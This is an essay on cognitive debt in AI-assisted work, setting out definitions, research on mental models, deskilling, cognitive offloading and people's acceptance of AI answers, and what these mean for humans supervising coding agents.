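# Cognitive debt in AI-assisted work and the reliability of human oversight

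## Mental models and the work of supervising

Cognitive debt is the gap between what people understand about a system and what they need to understand to change, explain or supervise it. The term spread in 2025 and 2026, when AI tools began to produce code and documents faster than people could read them. It applies primarily to software teams, but also wherever a person is responsible for work that an AI system has done.

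Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, saw the problem in an entrepreneurship course where she had encouraged student teams to use AI to build products quickly. At first this worked well, and the teams got their products to users and received feedback. Storey (2026) reports in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that by week eight one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something in an unexpected place. The students blamed messy code and hurried architecture. When she questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system fitted together, and nobody had written the reasons down. In LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026), she described a team on which a single student had supervised the AI and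 knew the code better than the others. Even that student could not make the changes, because every attempt broke something else.

Storey is recalling one course she taught, without measurements, and she acknowledges that the code may also have been messy. Still, her diagnosis calls for a different repair than the students' diagnosis does.

The students blamed technical debt. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with borrowing in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on software for managing cash investments. He wrote that shipping first-time code is like going into debt. It speeds a team up so long as the team soon repays with a rewrite, and every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest. Developers now use the term for shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder, but Cunningham meant something narrower. He later explained in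 *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor* that the debt builds up when programmers learn something about their problem and fail to put it back into the program, and that he never meant the metaphor to excuse careless code. In his account, programmers understand more than their code reflects. Storey's students instead lacked an understanding of the code they already had, and tidying it would have left their questions unanswered.

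### What a mental model is for

The students lacked a usable mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system works. In *Mental Models, Psychology of*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2002) defines a mental model as a representation of some domain or situation that supports understanding, reasoning and prediction. For example, most people can say at once that they could throw a potato further than a potato chip, even if they have thrown neither.

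Engineers who studied the operators of automatic machinery also needed the concept, but used it loosely. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed the existing definitions and chose a functional one, in which mental models are the mechanisms people use to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict what state it will be in next. They worried that "mental model" might be just another word for knowledge, and conceded that their definition did not resolve this. But the definition is practical, because one can ask a person for a prediction or an explanation and check whether it is right.

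Suppose a shop wants its website to round prices differently. A developer with a good mental model of the program can predict that the change will also affect tax totals and refunds. If refunds are a penny off the next morning, she can explain why. Perhaps the refund code rounds a figure that another part of the program has already rounded. She also knows where to look, since only a few of the several hundred files could produce that error. A colleague without this mental model can still make the change, but he learns what it did only afterwards, when customers report problems.

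Experiments support at least part of this. Gentner describes 1984 work by Kieras and Bovair in which people who had a causal model of a simulated device operated it more accurately and diagnosed its malfunctions better than people who had learned only the operating procedure.

People can also hold a wrong mental model without sensing that it is incomplete. Gentner's example is the household thermostat. Some people treat it like a gas pedal and turn it up high to warm the house faster, but in most homes the thermostat only sets a target temperature and the furnace runs at a constant rate. The researcher Willett Kempton found both beliefs in interviews, then found matching patterns in records of household thermostat settings. The mistaken belief wasted fuel, but the people who held it didn't notice a gap in their understanding because they already had an explanation.

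### Naur's theory of the program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) went further and argued that the main thing programmers produce is knowledge of this sort, rather than a text, as was commonly thought. He reasoned that every program in use will need modification, and that modifying it well requires knowledge beyond the text and its documentation. Naur called this knowledge the theory of the program. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity when he can carry it out intelligently and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is as it is, and can respond constructively to requests for changes.

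The argument depends on that last ability. To fit a new demand into an existing program, someone has to see how the demand resembles what the program already does. Naur held that criteria cannot capture such resemblances, just as they cannot capture the likeness between two faces or two tunes. He compared this to Newtonian mechanics, where a student who can recite the laws but does not see that they apply to both a pendulum and a planet does not yet have the theory. If rules cannot express the judgement of similarity, documents cannot contain it, and the theory stays with the people who built the program.

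He supported this with the case of a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A had written the compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B contracted with group A for the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, the design ideas that group B submitted for review ignored facilities already built into the compiler's structure and relied on patches that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With that help, group B succeeded. Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without any guidance from group A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but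 shapeless additions had made it useless.

The documentation had discussed the neglected facilities at length. Group B, which Naur describes as highly motivated, therefore had the relevant facts but did not see that they applied. His point about similarity explains this better than missing information does.

Naur's case is limited as evidence. He drew on his own experience and on what people with first-hand knowledge had told him. He had no comparison group, and ten years of changes can spoil a program for other reasons, such as deadlines. A single compiler also can't prove his most drastic conclusion, that nobody can re-establish a theory from documentation alone. He softened that conclusion himself, because he thought that in practice the people who take over an abandoned program will nearly always know something of the original team's theory. They can then rebuild a theory with a lot of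 work, though it may differ from the first.

Naur considered a program alive while a team that has its theory remains in control of it, and dead once that team dissolves, though a dead program may keep running and producing useful results. The death becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this test, the students' product was close to dead in week eight, even though the team that built it was still together. Naur held that the theory belongs to the team, so no one person has to know everything. Storey likewise asks only that a team share enough understanding to change the system safely.

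### Noticing, finding the cause and stepping in

People who no longer build or steer a system still need a mental model of it. Rouse and Morris describe how researchers on machine control began to replace the word "manual" with "supervisory" as the human's job became watching automatic systems to detect, diagnose and compensate for failures. Human oversight of AI consists of the same three tasks, and each requires different knowledge.

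Error messages and failed tests reveal some faults. To notice a silent defect, which no such signal reveals, a person needs an expectation of what the system should be doing. Noticing it also depends in part on knowing which cues to attend to. In a 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens, which Rouse and Morris recount, people who had trained by controlling a system by hand later monitored its automatic operation better than people who had trained by monitoring it. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had learned to use different information.

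Users of AI coding tools can notice many problems just by having a clear idea of what they asked for. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users in August and September 2026 and asked why they intervened. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the AI had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% intervened because it had changed more than they had requested. A person can see both problems without knowing the code well. But 51% also found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and a clear idea of the request does not help much with that.

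Finding the cause of a symptom requires knowing the system's structure, including which parts feed which others, and so which could have produced the symptom. Naur also gave an example of this, a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. Other groups ran particular installations of the system. They had documentation and full guidance from the producer, but regularly had problems that these programmers solved easily.

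Intervening in a system requires knowing what the change will affect. A repair that removes the symptom may break something that depended on the old behaviour, and to foresee this a person has to know what depends on the part and why it is the way it is. Stopping a system or undoing its last change requires much less knowledge. The students noticed faults easily because their product broke in front of them, but they ran into trouble when they tried to find the causes and make repairs.

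The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how the acts of supervising depend on one another. In Gentner's account, the operators noticed that the reactor's coolant water was at high pressure, concluded that there was too much of it, and pumped much of it out. In fact the level was dangerously low, and the remaining water was turning to steam, which drove the pressure up. The operators had noticed a real sign, but they misjudged its cause, so their response made matters worse.

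### How work with a coding agent goes

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits and runs code by itself in response to a request. Wu and colleagues report that 31% of developers in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, said they used AI agents, as did 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends a fixed order of work for larger tasks with its agent Claude Code. The developer describes what she wants in ordinary language, and the agent reads files and answers questions without changing anything. It then writes a plan, which she can edit and must approve. Next it edits the files and runs the tests, repeating until the tests pass. Finally, it records the change with a description and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the team's shared code. For a small fix, Anthropic advises skipping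 the plan.

According to Anthropic's documentation, by default the agent must ask permission for everything except reading. A broader setting also lets it edit files without asking, and a still broader one lets it do nearly everything while a second AI model blocks commands that look risky. Developers want the broader settings, Anthropic writes in its guide, because after the tenth approval "you're not really reviewing anymore, you're just clicking through."

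The natural things for the developer to read are therefore the plan, before the work, and the diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes, afterwards. She does not have to read what happens in between. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* describes the typical flow as refining the plan and then accepting the agent's edits automatically. The tool does not require her to read the diff either. Unless her team requires more, she can approve the plan, see that the tests have passed, have another agent review the change, and merge it.

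Developers use this freedom in different ways. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, and had them diagram how they worked. The researchers compared the diagrams with the stages the engineer Thomas Sheridan set out for supervising autopilots and industrial robots: plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn. Planning and teaching had largely merged, since a plan in plain language already serves as the agent's instruction. Monitoring had split in two, as developers sometimes followed the agent's reasoning and commands as they appeared, and sometimes waited while they worked with another agent or, in one case, watched YouTube. Checking the finished work had become a separate stage, review, in which developers might read the diff, run tests or just try the new feature.

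The last stage of Sheridan's scheme, in which the supervisor learns from what happened and plans better next time, had changed most. Park and colleagues found that when developers did this at all, they tended to write the lesson into a file for the agent to use in later tasks. The note improves the agent's next attempt, whether or not the developer's own mental model has also improved.

The evidence on how closely people read AI output is so far mostly opinion and self-report. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two round tables of researchers and practitioners who had observed developers accepting AI-written code with limited scrutiny. Developers' own accounts are more mixed. Wu and colleagues surveyed volunteers and do not claim that their results represent all developers. In their survey, 52% said that they carefully reviewed most or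 all of the code their agents wrote. When asked how they review, 56% named inspecting diffs and 38% named relying on automated tests. Yet 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

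## What cognitive debt means

Whether a developer who approves such code takes on cognitive debt depends on the definition, and researchers use at least four.

### Rival definitions

Kosmyna and colleagues introduced the term in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an experiment on essay writing. According to Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, the participants who wrote with ChatGPT showed the weakest neural connectivity and felt the least ownership of their essays. Debt in this sense is a decline in one person's mental engagement. Choudhuri and colleagues, who surveyed 299 science and engineering students, use the term similarly and propose a cycle in which students who keep delegating become less able to work alone, and so delegate more. Neither usage refers to anything specific that a person should understand. An expert who dictates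 a routine letter to ChatGPT may understand every line despite being barely engaged, and a newcomer can concentrate on a program all day without understanding it.

Storey moved the concept from the individual to the team, defining cognitive debt as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of a system over time. Individual developers may feel it as confusion or lost confidence, but Storey locates the debt in the gaps that accumulate across the team, so one developer's ignorance is not debt by itself.

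In a blog post, Storey described cognitive debt as a gap between a system's evolving structure and the team's understanding of it. More recently, in *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) described it as the "absence or erosion" of shared understanding, to the point where no one can confidently explain the system or predict the impact of a change. Adding "absence" improves the definition, because a team that works through a coding agent may never have had that understanding to lose. But "no one" implies that a team with a single knowledgeable member has no debt, even though Storey elsewhere lists dependence on one such person among the signs of it.

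*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) instead defines cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between the understanding available to a person or team and the understanding that their current or future software work requires. Incomplete understanding is a concern only when it is insufficient for the work, so one developer's ignorance is not necessarily a problem if a colleague can make up for it. The paper adopts this only as a working definition, to decide which blog posts and articles belong in its review. Its abstract describes the debt more loosely, as the much larger gap between what a system does and what developers understand about it.

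Oertel and colleagues define individual cognitive debt more narrowly, as a person's insufficient comprehension of a system for performing a specific task. Debt in this sense can be measured, and they did so by planting errors in code and counting how many their participants found. The definition applies equally to a developer who meets an unfamiliar system and to one who has forgotten her own. It excludes anything that builds up over months and anything a colleague could supply.

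Suppose four developers maintain a payroll program, and only one of them understands how it calculates tax. Under Oertel and colleagues' definition, each of the other three is in debt when asked to change a tax rule, but not when asked to move the company logo on the payslip. Under Storey's latest wording, the team has no debt because someone can explain the system. Under Tavantzis and colleagues' definition, the team has no debt while the tax specialist is around, but it has a great deal once she resigns if a tax reform is due. We can't tell whether there is debt in Kosmyna and colleagues' sense without knowing how engaged the four were when they did the work.

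Of these definitions, the most useful for thinking about oversight is the one that compares what people understand with what they need to understand to do their work. Nobody understands all of a large system, so a definition that compared people's understanding with the whole system would put every team in debt and would not separate dangerous ignorance from harmless ignorance. The definition based on need also applies to individuals as well as teams, and it extends beyond software to any work a person is responsible for, including supervision. A reviewer who has to notice a silent defect needs different knowledge from a developer who has to move a feature to a new database, so either can be in debt when the other is not.

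To apply the definition, someone has to say what the work requires. Future work is partly a guess, so the size of the debt is partly a forecast. "Available" is also ambiguous now that a developer can ask an agent how the code works. Storey includes AI agents among the places where the theory of a system resides, alongside people, documents and tests. If an agent's explanations counted as the team's understanding, the debt would shrink with every better model. It seems safer to count only what people themselves understand. An agent that explains code well then makes the debt easier to reduce, but someone still has to suspect a problem before asking about it.

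### Comprehension, intent and verification debt

Many writers treat comprehension debt as the same thing as cognitive debt, and the software engineer Addy Osmani does so explicitly. His *Comprehension Debt* (2026) defines it as the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands. The two are measured differently, though. If an agent doubles the size of a program with code that nobody will ever need to touch, his comprehension debt roughly doubles, while cognitive debt hardly changes. Tavantzis and colleagues observe that recent work tends to draw a different distinction, using "comprehension debt" for individuals and "cognitive debt" for groups. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) describes comprehension debt as a deferred cost that appears when a team produces software faster than it can learn to explain, test, modify and justify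 it.

Intent debt comes from Storey's triple debt model, which divides a software system into its goals, its code and people's shared understanding of it, and assigns a debt to each. Technical debt is in the code, cognitive debt is in people, and intent debt consists of missing or outdated records (specifications, tests, notes on why the team decided something). A privacy rule that two people remember and nobody has written down is intent debt. Storey expects the debts to make one another worse. Newcomers cannot form an accurate mental model of a system whose purpose nobody recorded, developers who misunderstand a system make poor changes to its code, and messy code is harder to understand. She also thinks AI may reduce technical debt, by tidying code and writing tests, while the other two grow. The team would then have code in good order but be no better able to change it. Storey offers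 the model as a way of reasoning and does not measure any of these effects.

Cognitive debt and intent debt can occur separately. If a developer knows exactly why refunds round down but has told nobody, her team has intent debt, even though she has no trouble making changes. If she writes the reason down and then leaves, the team has the record but may not know how to use it, as happened to Naur's group B. Good records therefore do not eliminate cognitive debt, but Storey argues that nobody can repair it without them, because reasons that go unrecorded at the time may be impossible to recover later. She acknowledges that some practitioners disagree and think a team can reconstruct whatever it turns out to need.

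Verification debt is about outputs. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), a paper on scientific research, defines it as the checking that remains to be done before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. The unchecked output may well be correct. A researcher can leave an AI's speculative idea unchecked for months without creating debt, as long as everybody can see that it is speculative. The debt begins when she designs an experiment around the idea, and each further step that depends on it makes a mistake more serious. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) applies the term to software teams whose agents produce more than the team can verify. The results it lists include weak tests, hidden regressions (old features that a change has broken without anyone noticing) and dependencies that nobody has validated.

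Checking something often requires understanding it, so the two debts tend to grow together, but in mathematics one can be large while the other is small. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. As Celik and Al-Hashimi explain, formal verification, in which a computer checks each step of a proof, can establish that the proof is valid for the statement as encoded. People still have to judge whether the encoded statement is the problem they meant, and what the proof contributes to mathematics. People were still trying to understand that manuscript a month later, when OpenAI released more than 700 others. A proof can therefore pass its formal check while hardly anyone understands it. The opposite is common in ordinary programming, where someone who has just written a program by hand may understand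 it thoroughly but not have tested it.

### Deskilling and the colonoscopy study

Deskilling is the loss of a general ability through disuse. A much-discussed example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, mainly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for detecting these growths. The centres then used the AI in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

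*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding one were about 31% lower. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that drop could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same.

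The design cannot show that the AI caused the decline. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, and the patients in the two periods differed. For example, women made up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for measured differences, but Zhou thinks that others probably remain. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. He also doubted that someone with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Perhaps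 the doctors had only changed their habits, in a way that hurt their performance when the AI was off.

A Norwegian trial gives his doubt some support. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. From before the AI to after its removal, this rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2% among experienced doctors and rose from 31.9% to 36.3% among less experienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant, and individual doctors went in both directions. The Polish doctors, by contrast, were still using AI in their other examinations when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work. Pedersen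 and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Their own trial is not decisive either, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors may get better or worse over two years for reasons unrelated to AI.

Deskilling in colonoscopy is thus possible but unproven. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the wider evidence that reliance on AI impairs doctors' performance, and concluded that this evidence comes from single studies or studies with limited designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

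The Polish effect, if it is real, is deskilling rather than cognitive debt. The doctors may have lost an ability they use with every patient, and they would need practice to recover it. A developer with cognitive debt on the payroll program needs to study that program, but she may still be superb on one she built herself. Oertel and colleagues describe a focus group whose 22 participants also separated cognitive debt from the decay of skills. They saw cognitive debt as the risk that an organisation accepts responsibility for parts of a system it does not fully understand. By this standard, the declines that Kosmyna and Choudhuri describe are closer to deskilling. The two problems can still aggravate each other, since a developer who is out of practice at reading code will take longer to learn any program.

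### Hard cases

Almost every program relies on libraries, packages of ready-made code that outsiders wrote, and often nobody on the team has read them. Tavantzis and colleagues mention this to show that partial understanding is not new. Measured against what the team needs to understand, an unread library is usually not a debt. A team that uses a library for calendar dates needs to know what the library does, such as how it treats 29 February, but not how its code works. Debt appears if the team must work around a fault in the library, or if the maintainers abandon it.

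Code from an agent can differ from a well-kept library in an important way, even though nobody on the team wrote either one. The library has maintainers who understand it and many other users who run into its faults first. The agent's code may have neither, in which case only the team could understand it.

Old code whose author has left is harder to classify. In Naur's terms the program is dead, and under Storey's and Osmani's definitions the team would be in debt from the day the author left. Roychoudhury and colleagues would not call this cognitive debt, since they reserve the term for software that AI agents generated or maintain. That restriction looks arbitrary, because the team's trouble is the same whoever wrote the code. Under a definition relative to need, the team has little debt as long as the program works and nobody expects to change it. If a new law then requires a change, the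 debt becomes large, even though the code and the team's knowledge of it are the same as before. An accountant would call this a contingent liability, an obligation that falls due only if some event occurs. For a program that handles money or medical records, such an event is likely enough that a team should assume some debt from the start.

A team can safely forget how a prototype worked if it discards the prototype and understands what it learned from it. Some of the practitioners who responded to Storey treat prototypes as disposable for this reason. The risk arises when customers like the prototype and the team decides to build on it, because the team suddenly needs to understand much more about how it works. Storey's own students may have had this problem. She thinks they were right to seek feedback quickly, but they then had to keep changing what they had built.

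A developer who delegates nearly everything but verifies closely may have little verification debt. Whether she has cognitive debt depends on how she checks. If she traces how the code arrives at its results, she builds a mental model of it. Oertel and colleagues cite a small study by Qiao and colleagues in which 15 developers understood an existing program no better with an AI assistant than without one, but understanding was better among those who verified often. Causation might run the other way, since people who understand a program find it easier to check. A developer who only confirms that the program behaves as requested can be confident in it now but not know how to handle a later request that her tests do not cover. Osmani gives the example of an item on a web page that turned completely transparent when a user dragged it. Nobody had written a test for this because nobody had thought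 of it.

Finally, a team may put off understanding on purpose. This is still debt, because the gap in understanding is just as large when it is intended, but it need not be a mistake. The comparison with borrowing fits this case best. Storey allows that a team can knowingly trade understanding for speed. Celik and Al-Hashimi would let research proceed before all checks are done, provided that a named person examines what the next step depends on and explicitly accepts leaving the rest unchecked.

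### Principal, interest, repayment and default

A team takes on cognitive debt when it saves time by skipping learning, and that skipped learning is the principal it owes. Oertel and colleagues point out that a developer who saves time by having an AI generate code may only be deferring the work until someone must correct, extend or verify the code. That later work can take more time than the developer originally saved.

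The interest is the extra burden of working without that understanding. Storey mentions heavier reviews, harder debugging, slower training of newcomers, and stress. The principal can also grow by itself, because sources, assumptions and earlier decisions become harder to reconstruct over time. People repay the debt by learning how the system works and why. The team defaults when the system needs a change that nobody can make safely, and they must abandon it, freeze it or start again.

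Cognitive debt differs from financial debt in several ways. No lender sends a statement or refuses a further loan. A team that retires a program nobody understood never has to repay the debt. Some debt may be impossible to repay, because the only person who knew the reason for a decision has left without recording it. The person who takes on the debt is also often not the one who repays it. A developer who merges code she has not read saves an hour, and a colleague spends a day on the resulting fault months later. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe the same transfer in science, from authors to the reviewers of their papers. They add that research never reaches a point where someone has established every proposition, and that trying to get there would bring research to a halt. Eliminating all cognitive debt is therefore not a sensible goal.

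In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, the engineer Vivek Haldar objects to the word "debt" because it makes borrowing sound bad. Sensible people borrow to buy houses or build factories, he argues, and financiers call this leverage, which can multiply gains or ruin the borrower. He thinks a start-up that does not yet know whether anyone wants its product should take on technical debt, because it needs speed more than beautiful code. He would judge cognitive debt the same way, by whether the team understands the risk it is taking.

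Haldar supports this by appealing to abstraction, the practice of hiding details behind a simpler description. Programmers do not inspect the machine instructions that their compilers produce, and they can build large systems only because they are free to forget those details. He therefore asks developers to understand the right layer in enough detail for the decision at hand, which is close to the definition relative to need. He concedes that agents are not yet as reliable as compilers and still make mistakes that someone has to catch, so for most programs developers cannot forget the code and trust the description. He thinks they already can for some kinds of application.

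Taking on debt helps a team only if it knows what it owes, and Osmani argues that with cognitive debt it usually does not. With technical debt, a team typically chose the shortcut, knows roughly where it is and can schedule the repair. The gap in understanding grows without anyone choosing it, over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine, the tests passed and another change was waiting. Osmani overstates the contrast a little, since technical debt can also be inadvertent, as Storey notes. But slow builds and tangled code give a team some warning of technical debt, whereas a gap in understanding can exist even when the code looks clean and passes its tests.

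Some of Storey's readers were harsher, arguing that teams in this position have simply neglected good engineering, such as clear specifications and rigorous reviews, rather than taken on a debt. Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI has made adding to a program so easy that even disciplined teams must deliberately slow down for their understanding to keep pace.

Osmani's objection doesn't refute Haldar's principle, since Haldar himself makes knowing the risk a condition, but it does restrict where teams can apply the principle. A team can sensibly take on cognitive debt in a prototype that it will delete, or a report generator that it could switch off for a week, because it can limit the loss without knowing exactly what it fails to understand. It can't limit the loss this way for a payment system, so it would need to know how much it doesn't understand. A research group can list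 the claims it has not checked, but listing what a team does not understand is much harder. People with a wrong mental model, like the householders who used their thermostats as gas pedals, do not notice that anything is missing.

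## Why delegated work leaves less understanding behind

A developer who writes a program by hand can also form a wrong mental model of it, but she keeps discovering errors in that model as she works. If an agent writes the program, she misses many of those chances to correct her understanding.

### What the work teaches

Suppose a clinic wants its system to text patients a reminder the day before each appointment. A developer who builds this by hand has to decide how the program will time each text. It could schedule the reminder when a patient books, or look up the next day's appointments every afternoon. She realises that patients often move their appointments, which would leave the scheduled reminders wrong, so she chooses the afternoon lookup. Months later she will probably remember the choice and the reason for it, because she had to weigh the alternative. A colleague who reads the finished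 code sees the afternoon lookup but not the option she rejected.

Her first version texts patients at three in the morning because the server's clock is set to another country's time. The bug is easy to fix, but she has also learned that anything in the program that depends on the time of day can easily break. If the website later shows the wrong opening hours, she will check the server's clock first.

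When the developer tries the feature on real records, she finds that one mother gets two identical texts because both her children have appointments on the same day. She had thought of a reminder as a message to the patient, but now sees that it goes to whoever brings the patient and should name the child. This had never come up at the clinic. Storey argues that to solve a problem well, a developer must keep using her mental models of the problem and the system to correct each other. When AI builds the solution, this process stops, and her understanding of the problem tends to stay as it was.

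An agent might make the same choice, run into the same clock error and fix it within minutes. The developer then receives tidy code, a clear summary and a list of passed tests, with no muddled explanation or failed test to give her a reason to look closer. If the agent's tests use invented patients who each have their own phone number, nobody will notice the problem with siblings until a parent complains.

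Much of this account is inference. Storey argues, without testing it, that the effort of writing even messy code leaves a developer with at least a partial mental model. Oertel and colleagues reason similarly that people who designed and revised a solution can check the code against their memory of what they wrote and why. Experiments that compare hand-written with AI-written code change several things at once, including who makes the choices, who deals with the errors and how long people work on the task. To isolate the effect of errors, researchers could have one group repair a faulty program and show another group only the repaired version, so that both groups end up with the same program.

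Psychologists have more directly tested two narrower questions: how much people remember of information they stored in a tool, and how often they accept an AI's wrong answer.

### Offloading and memory

Risko and Gilbert define cognitive offloading as using "physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" so that the task takes less mental effort, and most researchers on the subject use their definition. Putting a dentist's appointment in a calendar is an example, since the person no longer has to remember the date. Asking an agent for a piece of code also fits the definition, though the person can be delegating much more than memory.

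People offload more than they need to. *Get the unbalance right*, an article on the after-effects of offloading, summarises research on reminders in which people also offloaded more if the experimenters had previously let them. People who were less confident in their performance relied on reminders more. *Offloading items from memory* reports that this was true even when their confidence was unrelated to how well they remembered. If the same holds for programming, developers who underrate themselves may delegate work they could have done and learned from.

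Offloading can also help people think. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) cites earlier findings that people who store information in a device then do better on unrelated tasks and remember unrelated information better. A developer who delegates a routine form may therefore have more attention left for the design. The paper itself examines how offloading affects people's memory of the material they offload.

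The researchers gave 172 students a copying task on a tablet. One window showed a layout of 12 pictures of everyday objects, which the student had to reproduce in a second window. Only one window was visible at a time, so students could memorise many objects at once or memorise a few and keep looking back. Looking back more often counted as more offloading, because the student was relying on the screen instead of memory. For half the students, the researchers made looking back slower by adding a two-second wait. After 20 layouts and some other tasks, everyone took an unexpected test that required them to rebuild each layout from memory.

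The students who could look back without waiting did so 3.6 times per layout on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They finished each layout in 49 seconds rather than 55, not counting the enforced waits, and were equally accurate. But in the later test they put 5.9 of the 12 objects in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the others. Grinschgl and colleagues found that the difference in offloading statistically accounted for most of this gap. They checked because the students who had to wait might have used those two seconds to rehearse what they had seen.

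A second experiment, with 172 new students and layouts of eight objects, examined whether it helps to know that a test is coming. Students who knew offloaded less and remembered more. Without the enforced wait, they placed 5.2 objects correctly, compared with 4.2 for students who did not know. Even among those who knew, students who offloaded more remembered less.

In the third experiment, the researchers forced half of another 172 students to offload as much as possible by letting them copy only one object before looking back. The layouts again had 12 objects, and half the students in each group knew about the test.

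| Condition | Time per layout | Objects later put in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Free to memorise, no warning of the test | 43 seconds | 4.7 of 12 |
| Free to memorise, warned of the test | 45 seconds | 5.2 of 12 |
| One object at a time, no warning | 35 seconds | 1.8 of 12 |
| One object at a time, warned | 45 seconds | 4.2 of 12 |

Students who were forced to offload and had no warning of a test remembered very little. Those who were warned did nearly as well as the students who had copied freely, although they still recognised fewer of the objects. Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that the warned students used the mental capacity freed by offloading to learn the layouts. They also took about ten seconds longer per layout than the unwarned students who were also forced to offload, so they may have used the time saved by offloading to learn.

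People who offload work can still learn from it, but they may need to make a separate effort to do so. Developers who delegate to an agent are usually in the same position as the students who got no warning, because they do not know which parts of the program they will have to explain or change later. Oertel and colleagues did not tell participants beforehand that their experiment would test comprehension, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard.

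The copying experiments differ from programming in important ways. The students were learning the positions of pictures, such as one of a saucepan, with no underlying reasoning to understand, and they took the test within about an hour. They also had to handle every object themselves, however much they offloaded. A developer can accept a file without looking at parts of it, so her loss could be greater, but these experiments did not measure that.

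### When people stop checking

Offloading still leaves a person in charge of the reasoning. Someone who uses a calculator decides what to calculate and notices if a restaurant bill comes to four thousand pounds. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose AI as a System 3, outside the brain, which can replace both. Their experimental results do not depend on whether this is the best description of the mind.

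In three experiments, a total of 1,372 people answered questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 of the 359 participants were randomly assigned to work alone. The other 238 could consult ChatGPT in a window beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. Participants could ask it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answers.

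Participants with access to a chatbot consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong, including the questions on which they never consulted it. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

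In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered their accuracy, but people followed wrong answers about as often with it (72%) as without it (75%).

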